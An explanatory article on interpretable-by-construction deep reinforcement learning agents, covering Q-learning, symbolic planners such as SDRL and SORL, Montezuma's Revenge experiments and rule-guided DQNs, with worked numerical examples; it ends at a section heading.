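# Self-explainable deep reinforcement learning: symbolic planning, Moore machine networks, generalized value functions and readable Q-networks

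## What makes a deep reinforcement learning agent self-explainable?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training adjusts that rule to maximize the total reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for the policy or for the estimates behind it. It has produced agents that play Atari video games from the screen image and agents that outperform human players at Go. The resulting policies are very hard to read because training produces only a large set of numerical weights.

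An agent is self-explainable, or interpretable by construction, if a person can explain its behaviour directly from the parts that choose its actions. This is useful mostly because people can inspect the agent before deployment. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a self-driving car or a medical system needs a policy that people can check in advance, for instance for whether it relies on meaningful relations or on accidental features of its training environment.

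### Q-values and how a network learns them

Many agents choose actions by way of a quantity called the Q-value, or action value. It is the total discounted reward the agent expects after taking a given action in a given state and then following its policy. "Discounted" means that a reward one step later counts for a fraction β of its size, a reward two steps later for β², and so on. (Textbooks usually write γ for this factor; the letter β keeps it apart from a second discount, which some agents apply to predictions of things other than reward.)

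Take a robot in room A with two doors. The left door pays 1 and ends the episode. The right door pays nothing and leads to room B, where the robot can go on, for a reward of 2, or stop, for a reward of 0; either ends the episode. With β = 0.9 the Q-values in room A are:

Q(A, left) = 1

Q(A, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

The robot should go right. With β = 0.4 the second value would fall to 0.8, and it should go left.

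The second line of that calculation already contains the idea behind most training methods. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. For one observed step from state s to state s′, with reward r, this gives the Bellman target:

y = r + β · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over the actions a′ available in s′

The classic Q-learning algorithm moves the current estimate a little towards the target after every step. Suppose the robot's estimate is still 0.5 for going right and 2 for continuing from room B. The target is 1.8, so the error is 1.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate for going right is 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.63, and it moves closer to 1.8 with repeated visits.

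Two rooms fit in a table of estimates, but the possible screens of a video game do not. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the state and puts out one Q-value per action, and the trained agent takes the action with the highest. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write its training loss as the average of

[y − Q(s, a; θ)]², where y = r + β · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

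Here θ denotes the network's current weights. The average is over steps drawn at random from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, so that a run of nearly identical frames does not dominate an update. The weights θ⁻ belong to the target network, an older copy refreshed only occasionally. Without it, every update would also shift its own target. DQN suits problems with a small set of discrete actions. For continuous control, such as setting a motor's torque, researchers more often train a policy network directly.

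A Q-value is easy to read but explains little about an agent's choice. The robot goes right because that action has a Q-value of 1.8 and the alternative has a Q-value of 1, but we can't tell from these numbers what it expects to find behind the door. A DQN also computes Q-values from the image through several layers of weights, which makes them hard to trace.

Memory also makes an agent harder to explain. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, and a robot at a junction may need to recall a signal it passed ten steps earlier. A recurrent policy therefore carries a memory vector h from one time step to the next. At time t, the network computes a new memory from the old one and the current observation, h(t) = f(h(t−1), o(t)), and uses it to pick the action. The agent can then act differently on two identical observations, and the reason is encoded in a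 vector of unlabelled numbers.

### Explaining afterwards, and explaining by construction

Most researchers leave the trained agent unchanged and explain it with a separate method, an approach called post hoc explanation. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) places 112 of 189 studies in this category. One common form of explanation is the saliency map, a heat map showing which pixels of the input image mattered for a decision. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes a way to compute it by blurring the image around one pixel, running the network again and measuring how much the output changes.

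Another is the surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the policy. VIPER, for example, fits decision trees to states and the actions a trained network took in them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) explains that VIPER favours critical states, where the gap between the state's value and the Q-value of the worst action is large. For the robot, this gap is 0.8 in room A and 2 in room B, so VIPER would train the tree more on room B.

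Surrogates are usually scored on fidelity, often measured as the share of steps on which the surrogate picks the same action as the original agent. *ReShap* (2026) reports this figure for decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression imitating agents trained with three algorithms. For one of the algorithms, it omits logistic regression on the games MsPacman and RoadRunner because the agent used only one distinct action in the recorded play. A surrogate that always picked that action would have perfect fidelity on those recordings without explaining anything about the agent.

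High agreement can also mislead in less obvious cases. A robot might be trained in a building where every open door happens to be green. Its network responds to the shape of the gap, while a tree fitted to its recorded steps splits on "the door is green". The two agree on every recorded step but disagree at the first open red door. Milani and colleagues note more generally that an imitation depends on the states that came up in the example runs, and that even a good one explains the approximation rather than the original policy.

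Explanations in words can be even less faithful to the agent's computation. Some researchers collect human explanations of an agent's moves and train a second model to produce similar ones, but nothing connects its sentences to the weights that produced the move. Milani and colleagues warn that such rationalizations may raise people's trust without giving them grounds for it.

Saliency maps are derived from the network itself, but they leave much of the interpretation to the viewer. Bekkemoen notes that a bright patch over a car does not show whether the network responds to the car, its colour or its edges. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues add a problem specific to agents that act over time: the features behind one action do not show how that action serves a long-term goal. A heat map over the right-hand door in room A would give no information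 about the reward in room B.

The most direct way to make an agent self-explainable is to use a simple model as its policy, such as a decision tree, a short formula or a list of rules. The explanation is then faithful because it is the policy. Bekkemoen found only 18 studies of this kind, all in environments whose states consist of a few meaningful features. This approach is harder to apply to raw images, and a tree that could handle a hard task might grow too deep for anyone to follow. Other designs therefore keep neural networks where they seem hard to replace and rebuild one part of the agent so that people can inspect it.

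### Four designs

| Design | Part made readable | What a reader gets | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic deep reinforcement learning (SDRL): a planner above neural networks | Task sequence | A plan made of named subtasks | How the networks carry out each subtask |
| Moore machine network: a recurrent policy with finite memory | Memory | A table of memory states, their actions and the moves between them | How the network turns images into symbols, and what the symbols mean |
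| Embedded self-prediction (ESP) model: Q-values computed from predictions | Predicted consequences | For each action, the expected amounts of features that people chose | How the network arrives at its predictions |
| Interpretable DQN (i-DQN): a Q-network with a key-value memory | Internal value computation | Stored patterns and their part in each Q-value | How the network encodes the image, and what a stored pattern stands for |

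Each of the four approaches explains a different aspect of an agent's behavior, and none is fully readable. A plan can show what a robot will attempt next, for example, but it does little to explain why the robot's arm moved left.

The surveys disagree on how to classify designs like these. *TREX* (2026) uses the common division between intrinsic methods, which restrict the agent to structures people can understand, and post hoc methods, which are applied after training. Glanois and colleagues instead distinguish interpretability, a passive property of a model, from explainability, an active operation on it from outside. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same two terms to distinguish supplying the content of an explanation from presenting it to a user. Bekkemoen divides the field into three classes and places SDRL, ESP and i-DQN in the middle one, which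 is for agents whose designers modify them before training to make them explainable.

Other authors sort methods by what gets explained, which puts the four in different categories. Milani and colleagues place Moore machines with explanations of long-term behaviour, ESP with explanations drawn from the task and the learning process, and i-DQN with methods that pick out important input features. Saulières also puts each in a separate class, with SDRL as inherently understandable, Moore machines as surrogate models, ESP as explanation by expected outcomes, and i-DQN as visual analysis of a network's internal representations.

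The term "self-explainable" has no fixed definition. Qing and colleagues reserve it for models that are transparent throughout training, yet they include VIPER's decision trees, which are extracted from an already trained network. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) likewise groups transparent architectures with rules extracted from a trained policy.

Much of this is a disagreement about classification, but the dispute over Moore machines is partly substantive. Baier and colleagues call finite-state machines post hoc representations, which is right about timing, since the machines are extracted from a recurrent network that has already been trained. But the extracted machine is itself a policy that can play the game. What a person reads from it is exactly true of the machine, and true of the original network only as far as the two behave alike.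 The machine therefore meets the definition of a self-explainable agent if it chooses the actions, but it is a surrogate if the original network still chooses them and the machine serves only as a diagram.

### Three tests

Three questions are therefore more useful than labels for judging any design: does the readable part determine the action, can people understand that part, and what are the drawbacks of including it?

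For post hoc methods, researchers often approach the first question by perturbation, removing the features or time steps that an explanation marks as critical and checking whether the agent's performance drops, as Cheng and colleagues describe. A built-in explanation allows a stricter check, because an experimenter can alter the readable part and see whether the action changes accordingly. If an explanation lists contributions, they should also add up to the difference being explained, which in room A is the 0.8 by which going right beats going left. The explanation must be part of the computation, but that may not be enough. Attention weights, which set how much each part of an input counts inside a network, help produce the action, yet researchers still dispute whether they explain it.

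Glanois and colleagues borrow two notions of what makes a model understandable. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its computation, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step makes sense on its own. A very deep decision tree is not simulatable, while a network with a handful of hidden units might be. Even a small tree can fail to be decomposable. The human study in *ReShap* used four questions based on a decision tree, with inputs such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615". A participant could trace that number down the branches correctly without knowing what Feature 2 measures.

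A more informative measurement is whether people who have seen an explanation can predict what the agent will do, but this has rarely been tested. Qing and colleagues tabulate 21 self-explainable models, all evaluated at least by a task score and by their own authors' description of the explanation. Only one of the 21 was also evaluated by testing users' predictions.

Making an agent self-explainable can lower its score and require extra training and human labour. Bekkemoen concludes that building explanations into an agent often improves its performance or leaves it unchanged, but this rests largely on results that the methods' inventors chose to publish. The same review cites a finding that attention modules can hamper an agent. Performance with an untested training algorithm is also uncertain, and an existing agent needs retraining or at least fine-tuning before it can explain itself this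 way. Vouros argues that nobody should choose between the two approaches merely by assuming that readability reduces accuracy, though he adds that a deep reinforcement learning agent may contain several interlocking models, so a weakness in one can affect the final outcome. Tables of scores rarely reflect the human labour, which includes defining the planner's symbols, choosing the features that an ESP agent predicts, or working out what a stored pattern in an i-DQN stands for.

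## How can a symbolic planner make an agent's behaviour readable?

Symbolic planning is much older than deep reinforcement learning. A person writes down, in a formal language, which actions exist, when each is possible and what it changes. A program called a symbolic planner then searches for a sequence of these actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. People can read the plan because a person named its actions, such as "climb down the ladder", "take the key" and "open the door". But the planner cannot learn from screen images which joystick moves will climb a ladder, and its plans may not work if the rules it was given are wrong.

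Symbolic deep reinforcement learning (*SDRL*; Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses a planner to choose the order of subtasks and trains a deep Q-network to carry out each one. A meta-controller keeps a score for every subtask and returns the scores to the planner, which uses them to search for a better plan. The planner and its rules came almost unchanged from an earlier system, PEORL.

### Rules and plans

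Both systems use the action language BC, a logical notation for what actions do. A symbolic state is a complete list of facts, such as where the agent is and whether a door is open. A dynamic law gives the effect of an action under stated conditions, and a static law links facts that hold at the same moment. Other laws forbid an action in certain states, or declare that a fact stays the same until something changes it. Without that last kind of law, a person would have to list everything that each action leaves unchanged.

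Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2018), in *PEORL*, give a small example. An agent stands on a grid, one cell short of a door, and its goal lies just beyond. In words, the rules include:

- Moving east takes the agent one cell east.
- An agent at the door cannot move east while the door is closed.
- Activating the door makes it active, if the agent is standing at it.
- Pushing an active door opens it.

A logic solver searches for a sequence of steps that satisfies all the rules. Here it returns four steps: move east, activate, push, move east. Anyone can look up the reason for each step in the rules. For example, the agent activates the door because a push opens only an active door.

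The rules leave out many details, though, which PEORL learned by trial and error. In one test, Yang and colleagues scattered bumpers over the grid that carried a penalty of 15 or 30 points. To get through the door, the agent also had to grip and push with a force from 20 up to 40 on a scale of 0 to 60, and it lost 10 points for each failure. The rules included none of this. An agent that only planned took the shortest route regardless of the bumpers and kept failing at the door because it never learned from its failures. PEORL learned to go round the bumpers and to open the door reliably.

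The other test was the Taxi domain, a standard problem in which a taxi fetches a passenger on a 5×5 grid and drives to a destination. When the shortest route was also the best, the plain planner scored highest and most steadily, so learning added nothing. Yang and colleagues then added a bonus for deliveries that passed through one cell. PEORL found the bonus, but the plain planner, an ordinary Q-learning agent and one with hand-made skills did not.

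SDRL removes two restrictions of PEORL. PEORL stored its values in tables, so it could not work from images. A person also fixed its goal state in advance, so the agent could improve how it reached that goal but could not choose a different one.

### From pixels to subtasks

To plan in a video game, SDRL must determine which symbolic facts are true of the current screen, a problem known as symbol grounding. Lyu and colleagues assume a ready-made function that takes a symbolic state and an image and returns true or false. For example, the function can check whether the player's character has picked up a key by testing whether their bounding boxes overlap. For their experiments, they wrote custom code to locate the character, ladders, platforms and a rotating skull.

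The same function turns each step of a plan into an option, a multi-step skill with a set of starting states, its own policy and a stopping condition. Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026) illustrate options in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* with a four-room building. Each option takes the agent from one hallway to another, and the primitive actions are single moves left, right, up or down.

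In SDRL, a planned step from symbolic state s to symbolic state s′ defines two of an option's three parts. The option can start on any image for which the function returns true for s, and it stops on any image for which the function returns true for s′. A DQN learns the third part, the policy, from the pixels.

The game gives no reward for most of these subtasks, so SDRL adds an intrinsic reward. The agent receives a bonus φ when it reaches the subtask's end state, and otherwise the intrinsic reward equals the environment's reward. In the video game experiment, φ was 1 and the penalty for losing a life was 1. SDRL stores each subtask's experience in a separate replay buffer, and an attempt ends when the agent succeeds or runs out of steps.

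### Scoring a subtask

The meta-controller works with a second reward, called extrinsic, which depends on whether the network has mastered the subtask. For a subtask g that starts in symbolic state s:

r_e(s, g) = −ψ, if the success ratio is below 0.9

r_e(s, g) = r(s, g), if the success ratio is 0.9 or more

The success ratio is the share of the previous 100 episodes in which the agent completed the subtask. ψ is a large penalty, and r(s, g) is the reward from the environment during the subtask. A subtask that would earn 300 points but succeeds only 80% of the time therefore counts as a loss.

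From these rewards, the meta-controller learns values by R-learning, an algorithm designed to maximize average reward per step instead of a discounted total. It keeps two numbers for each subtask: a relative value R and a gain ρ. After a subtask that leads from s to s′, it moves both a little towards new targets:

R(s, g) moves towards r_e − ρ(s, g) + max R(s′, g′)

ρ(s, g) moves towards r_e + max R(s′, g′) − max R(s, g′)

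Each maximum is over the subtasks g′ available in the state concerned. (Where Lyu and colleagues restate the first line for subtasks, they print s in place of s′ in the maximum. Their proofs need s′, which is also what their general definition of R-learning has.)

The quality of a plan is the sum of the gains of its steps:

quality = ρ(s₁, g₁) + ρ(s₂, g₂) + … + ρ(sₙ, gₙ)

After each round, SDRL writes the new gains into the planner's rules and looks for a plan of higher quality than the one it just tried. The planning goal consists only of this requirement and doesn't specify a state to reach. Untried subtasks start with a very large gain, so plans that include them rank high and the agent soon tries them. When no plan meets the requirement, the search ends and SDRL keeps the last plan.

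The robot in room A, with a reward of 1 by the left door or 2 by way of room B, shows how the sum works. Suppose the networks have mastered the three subtasks listed below and the values have stopped changing. The two update rules then imply that all subtasks available in a state share the same R, which can be written R(s), and that

ρ(s, g) = r_e(s, g) + R(s′) − R(s)

Let R be 0.5 in room A, 1.5 in room B and 0 once the episode is over. The gains are:

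Leave by the left door: 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5

Go to room B: 0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 1

Continue from room B: 2 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5

The one-step plan has a quality of 0.5, and the two-step plan has a quality of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the robot has just tried the left door, the planner must find a plan with a quality above 0.5, so it returns the two-step plan through room B. The search then stops because no plan has a quality above 1.5.

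The value of room B cancelled out of that sum. If it had settled at 0.2, the update rules would still hold, the two gains would be −0.3 and 1.8, and the quality would still be 1.5. So people can use quality to compare whole plans that start in the same place, but the gain of a single subtask doesn't measure what that subtask is worth.

### What the theorems guarantee

Lyu and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure, both assuming that R-learning converges. The first is that the search terminates if and only if an optimal symbolic plan exists. No optimal plan exists when a circular route earns a positive total, because another lap would always raise the plan's quality.

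By the second theorem, SDRL's plan when the search terminates is optimal, meaning that no other plan has a larger total extrinsic reward. The proof uses the same cancellation as the robot example. The intermediate values cancel in the sum, every plan starts from the same state, and nothing remains to be done in the final state, so ranking plans by quality is the same as ranking them by total extrinsic reward.

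The plan is optimal only among those that the rules can express, given what the networks have learned. If a network never learns to take a shortcut, the penalty ψ counts against every plan that uses it, so a longer route can be optimal.

The bigger weakness is the condition that R-learning converges. R-learning dates from 1993, and Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020) note in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* that its inventor gave no convergence proof. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* says it "seems to exhibit convergence problems" in some environments. When Yang and colleagues presented PEORL, they called R-learning's convergence with options an open question.

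Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024) later showed in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* that two related average-reward methods converge when the agent chooses among options, and they pointed out gaps in earlier proofs. In October 2026, Saha and colleagues obtained the first convergence rates for such methods, with a mean squared error roughly proportional to 1/k after k iterations.

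These proofs don't apply directly to SDRL because they cover tables of values and fixed options, whereas SDRL's options are networks still in training. The extrinsic reward of a subtask also jumps when its success ratio crosses 0.9, and it can jump back. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the values settle in practice.

### The Taxi test

Lyu and colleagues used the Taxi domain to test whether an agent without a fixed destination would change its plan when the rewards changed. The agent lost 1 point for each move and 10 for a wrong pick-up or drop-off. It could collect a coupon in one cell, only once, for 10 points. A successful delivery earned 50 points at first, and this reward fell by 5 after every 2,000 episodes, which made a sequence of ten tasks.

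In the first seven tasks, the best policy was to collect the coupon and then deliver the passenger. In the eighth, the reward for delivery fell from 20 to 15, and Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2021) explain in *TDM* that delivery was no longer worth the effort. The extra driving must therefore have lost the agent between 15 and 20 points. From then on, the best policy was to collect the coupon and leave the passenger behind.

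In results averaged over 10 runs, SDRL was the only agent that made the switch. PEORL went on delivering because delivery was its fixed goal. A third agent used successor representations, a common technique for tasks whose rewards change. It did not change its policy either, and delivered the passenger without ever collecting the coupon. SDRL had been slower than both in the first task because it had to discover that deliveries earned a reward.

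The result supports the open-ended planning goal but provides little evidence about deep learning, because SDRL stored its values in tables in this test, as PEORL does. The 2021 follow-up repeated the task sequence with ordinary Q-learning for comparison. Q-learning converged faster in the first task, but it often missed the best policy and did not adapt once it had settled on one.

### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

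The test with images used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer moves through a series of rooms. In the first room, the explorer must climb down to a key, worth 100 points, and carry it back up to a door, worth 300. Nothing else in the room gives a reward, and the best solution takes more than 200 moves, so an agent that tries moves at random almost never gets a reward. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) reports that a plain DQN scored 0 and that the best earlier deep learning system averaged 4.16.

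Lyu and colleagues described the room with six locations, from which they obtained 13 subtasks. The networks learned 10 of them, and the final plan used 7:

1. Middle platform to lower right ladder, without the key
2. Lower right ladder to lower left ladder, without the key
3. Lower left ladder to the key (100 points)
4. Back to the lower left ladder, with the key
5. Lower left ladder to lower right ladder
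6. Lower right ladder to middle platform
7. Middle platform to right door, with the key (300 points)

Over 10 runs, the agent found the first three steps of the plan after about 0.5 million samples (steps of play) and reached the maximum score of 400 at about 1.5 million. It mastered the sixth subtask before the third, as part of another plan, and the planner reused it.

Two of the six discarded subtasks did not help, although the networks learned them: walking to the door without the key and reaching the key from beside the skull. A third, going from the lower right ladder to the left of the skull, reached a success ratio of 0.9 and then quickly dropped back to 0, so the count of 10 learned subtasks includes one that the agent later lost. The networks never mastered the other three, which required moving between distant places, such as from the lower right ladder straight to the key.

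The effect of the 0.9 threshold on the plan can be calculated. Lyu and colleagues set the penalty ψ to 100 and subtracted 10 points for each reliable subtask to favour short plans. If this deduction applies only to subtasks that earn nothing in the game, the seven-step plan totals 100 + 300 − 5 × 10 = 350. A five-step plan that jumps from the lower right ladder to the key and straight back would total 370 if the networks could carry it out. They couldn't, so each jump counts as −100 and the total falls to 80. A person can correctly conclude from these numbers that the agent takes the longer route because its networks are not good enough at the shorter one.

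The comparison was with Kulkarni and colleagues' hierarchical DQN (hDQN), which also has two levels, but both are neural. The upper Q-network picks an object on the screen as a goal, and the lower one picks the moves to reach it. hDQN did not reliably score 400 by about 2.5 million samples, and its runs varied more. This fits the original results, in which the agent consistently scored around 400 only after Kulkarni and colleagues had trained the lower network for about 2.3 million steps and then both networks for another 2 million.

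SDRL was clearly faster, but it started with much more information. Both agents relied on custom object detection, but only SDRL had hand-written rules about how the explorer moves between places, and its subtasks already distinguished an explorer with the key from one without. hDQN had to discover a useful order of goals by trial and error. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of SDRL's advantage came from planning and how much came from the information it was given about the room.

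A score of 400 also covers only the first room. The survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) mentions an agent that reached 3,500 points using text instructions, and another, trained partly on expert play, that beat the first level. Later planner-based agents have not gone much further on this game. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yao, Qin and colleagues used a language model to label the skills but tested their agent on the same room, with the same maximum of 400.

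### What a person can read from the plan

Like SDRL, hDQN has named subtasks. In a test run that Kulkarni and colleagues describe, hDQN first chose the key as its goal and was killed by the skull. It then chose the bottom right ladder, the key and the door, and reached all three. This list of goals is easy to follow, but it only records what a Q-network selected, and the reasons for each selection remain in the weights.

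A planner adds to such a list by producing the whole sequence before the agent moves, so a person can inspect it and object to it. Its rules also connect the steps. For example, the explorer goes down to the key first because the last step requires having it. In their 2021 follow-up, Lyu and colleagues accept that hDQN is interpretable but rate their own agent's explanations as stronger, both as descriptions and as justifications. They based these ratings on their own judgement and did not test whether people understood or predicted either agent better.

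The plan determines which network is in control, but it explains almost nothing about behaviour within a subtask. Its seven steps cover more than 200 moves, or about 30 each, and a DQN chooses every move from the image. Each network has three convolutional layers and a layer of 512 units, which comes to about 1.7 million weights with the usual input of four frames of 84 × 84 pixels. A person can tell from the plan that the explorer is on the way to the lower left ladder, but not why it jumped at a particular moment or whether it would still jump in time if the skull moved faster.

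The subtask whose success ratio fell from 0.9 to 0 shows the same limit. The scores show that the skill failed and why the planner stopped using it, but not why the skill failed. Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure to the general instability of DQNs.

A readable plan can also be wrong about what is on the screen, because every line depends on the grounding function. If the detector mistakes a near miss for contact with the key, the plan will continue as though the explorer had the key, and nothing in its text will reveal the mistake.

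It might seem better to extend the rules all the way down to single moves. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, provide some evidence against this. Their agent, NEXUS, uses short rules to choose among neural skills. In the submarine game Seaquest, one rule sends the submarine to the surface when oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard. They compared NEXUS with NUDGE, an earlier agent whose rules choose individual actions:

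| Agent in Seaquest | What the rules choose | Rules | Conditions in the rules | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | Single actions | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, rules only | Skills | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, rules plus a learned choice | Skills | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The NEXUS figures are low partly because they leave out the neural skills, which now contain most of the complexity. Emunds and colleagues explicitly claim to explain only why the agent selects a skill and what it trained the skill to achieve, not how the skill works. The same is true of SDRL, whose intrinsic reward is also easy to state: reach the end state without dying.

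NEXUS reapplies its rules at every time step, so a person can see the reason for its current behaviour but has no plan to show what comes next. SDRL keeps the same subtask until the agent succeeds, dies or runs out of steps, and a person can already read the next line of its plan.

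## Must people write the symbols by hand?

SDRL's plans are readable because Lyu and colleagues named everything in them. They also wrote the rules and object detectors by hand. The main objection to planner-based agents is that someone must repeat this work for every new environment, and may not know enough about an unfamiliar one to do it.

Lyu and colleagues argue that a coarse model is enough. The rules only have to put the subtasks in a sensible order, because the networks learn how to carry out each one. People can also reuse the rules for other tasks in the same environment.

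### What a coarse model can leave out

Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar idea in OfficeWorld, a small grid where a robot fetches coffee and mail, delivers them to an office and visits four other marked places. People supply 14 propositions (statements that are true or false, such as "has coffee"), nine high-level actions with their preconditions and effects, and a function that determines which propositions are true in each state. A user can then set a task by stating a goal, such as "coffee delivered and mail delivered", without writing a new reward function, and the planner finds a plan.

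Some of the coarseness is deliberate. The skill for delivering coffee makes no reference to coffee and ends when the robot is at the office, so the robot can use the same skill to deliver mail. The plan can also leave the order of some steps open. The robot must get the coffee before delivering it, but it learns to choose whether to fetch the coffee or the mail first based on its position.

On the last of four OfficeWorld tasks, this agent came within about 10 steps of the best route after 70,000 training steps. A hierarchical learner with the same skills but no plan needed at least 1.8 million steps to do as well, and ordinary Q-learning found the best route after 3.85 million. The agent and the hierarchical learner had both already practised their skills for 5 million steps on each of the three earlier tasks, which these counts exclude. The hierarchical learner eventually came slightly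 closer to the best route than the agent did, because the agent's plan rules out some good policies along with many bad ones.

The other test was a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft. An agent carrying wood that walks across a tool bench automatically turns the wood into a plank, even if it needs the wood for something else. The coarse model left this out, which caused problems. The agent with a flexible order of steps did no better than the learner without a plan. It improved when Illanes and colleagues had it check which part of the plan remained valid and resume from there, but it still did not find high-quality policies.

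Their theory explains the difference. They prove that the best policy that follows the plan always reaches the goal if the model is consistent. A model is consistent if each skill, performed optimally, always finishes and changes exactly the facts listed in its rule. The defence of coarse models is therefore convincing when they leave out details, such as how to fetch wood, but not when they leave out side effects of fetching it. Illanes and colleagues point out that writing a consistent model is hard because its author has to foresee how optimal policies will behave in a complex environment.

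### Learning the rules

An agent can also learn the rules. *Creativity of AI* (Zhuo, Deng and colleagues, 2021) describes SORL, which starts with no rules. For the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, people supply five propositions (four locations and whether the key is still there) and the function that reads them off the screen. The agent moves at random until one of these facts changes, then records the facts before and after. Each new pair becomes a rule whose precondition is the complete list of facts before the change and whose effect is whatever changed.

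SORL then trains a network to produce each effect, while a planner searches for plans with a higher total reward, as in SDRL. During exploration, SORL also gives each rule a bonus of c × (1 − success rate), where c is a constant, so the planner favours skills the agent has not yet mastered.

The agent learned 11 rules and 7 skills. It reached the maximum score of 400 after 0.7 million samples, while SDRL and the hierarchical DQN each needed more than 1.5 million. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the gain to reusing skills. SORL has one skill for walking to the right door, which it first learns without the key. It then needs only a little practice to do the same with the key, whereas SDRL trains a separate skill for each case.

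This is good evidence that nobody needs to write the rules for this room. But people still solved much of the problem by choosing the vocabulary, since the five propositions are almost exactly the facts that matter for the solution.

SORL's learned rules list as preconditions everything that was true when the agent first made a move, whereas a hand-written rule lists only what the move requires. For example, the rule for walking from the middle ladder to the right ladder includes the condition that the key is still in place, although the explorer could make the same walk if the key were gone. A person who read that precondition as a reason would wrongly conclude that the walk depends on the key.

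SORL identifies its rules only by number, and Zhuo and colleagues added descriptions by hand. Their list describes act1 as the walk to the right door, but in their detailed example act1 leads to the right ladder. This is presumably a slip. It doesn't affect the planner, which doesn't use the descriptions, but it could mislead a reader.

A language model can write rules too. In *Learning from Less*, Ye, Arenz and Kersting (2025) asked GPT-4o for the rules of DoorKey, a grid world in which an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. People checked and corrected the rules, and the environment supplied the symbolic facts directly.

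Dylan is a differentiable planner, meaning that gradient descent can adjust it as it adjusts a neural network. It replaces true and false with numbers between 0 and 1. If "has the key" has a value of 0.9 and "is at the door" a value of 0.8, a rule that needs both gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Dylan learns how much weight to give each planning rule, which affects how it searches. A planner that always follows one path as deep as it goes may circle between two doors forever, and Dylan can learn to search more broadly where that happens.

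Ye and colleagues first gave Dylan a set of ready-made skills to combine. It fetched the key in 100% of runs, reached the red door in 100%, and reached the goal without entering a trap in 98.2%. An agent trained with PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, did so in 63.8%, 53.2% and 42% of runs. But the PPO agent had been rewarded only for reaching the goal, which it did every time. The comparison therefore shows that a planner can recombine skills for new tasks, but not whether it would beat a network trained for each task.

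### Rules as hints

Dylan is mainly used to supply extra reward. It makes a plan, and the learning agent earns a bonus for completing each step in order. On a 16 × 16 grid, PPO learned the task only with these bonuses, in results averaged over three runs. But in this role the planner doesn't choose any actions. The finished agent is an ordinary neural network, and the plan describes what its trainers encouraged it to do, which may not be what it does.

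*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) also uses rules as guidance, and allows for the rules being wrong. Its agent, SR-DQN, is a DQN with a short list of suggestions. In DoorKey, for example, one suggestion is to pick up a key if it matches the colour of a door and the agent is carrying nothing. People supply the propositions, the function that evaluates them and a confidence level ρ for the rules, but earlier systems learned the rules in easier versions of the tasks.

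Each action gets a weight w, equal to ρ if the rules suggest it and 1 − ρ if they don't. When the agent explores, it picks actions at random in proportion to these weights. With ρ = 0.8 and one suggestion among five actions, it follows the suggestion half the time. When it isn't exploring, it takes the action with the highest adjusted Q-value:

adjusted Q = Q × (1 + ε × w)

Here ε is the exploration rate, which falls during training and reduces the influence of the rules as it does so. Suppose the network gives 0.50 to picking up the key, which the rules suggest, and 0.55 to moving forward. At ε = 0.3 the adjusted values are:

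Pick up the key: 0.50 × (1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.62

Move forward: 0.55 × (1 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.583

The agent picks up the key. At ε = 0.05 the values are 0.52 and about 0.556, so it moves forward. Veronese and colleagues let ε fall to 0.05 in OfficeWorld but stopped lowering it at 0.3 in DoorKey, so the rules in DoorKey could still change a close decision at the end of training.

In an 8 × 8 DoorKey grid with two or four keys, SR-DQN got more than twice the average return of a plain DQN. It also beat a DQN with a reward machine, which gives extra reward for progress through specified stages. On a 16 × 16 grid, SR-DQN was the only one of the three with an acceptable return when there were one or two keys, but with four keys all three did poorly. Checking the rules added no more than about 5% to training time.

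The agent did worse when ρ was 0.5 or less, and also when it was close to 1, so some distrust of the rules helped. But these rules were incomplete rather than false. The rules for delivering coffee, for instance, were of limited use in a task that also involved mail. Veronese and colleagues did not test how much damage false rules would do.

They also say their method makes the agent more interpretable, which is doubtful. If the agent picks up a key, the rule may have caused it, or the network may have already given that action the highest Q-value. Telling which requires comparing the Q-values before and after the adjustment, and the Q-values themselves remain unexplained. The agent can overrule the rules, which lets it tolerate bad ones but also means that a person can't rely on the rules to explain what it does.

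### Symbols that grow with experience

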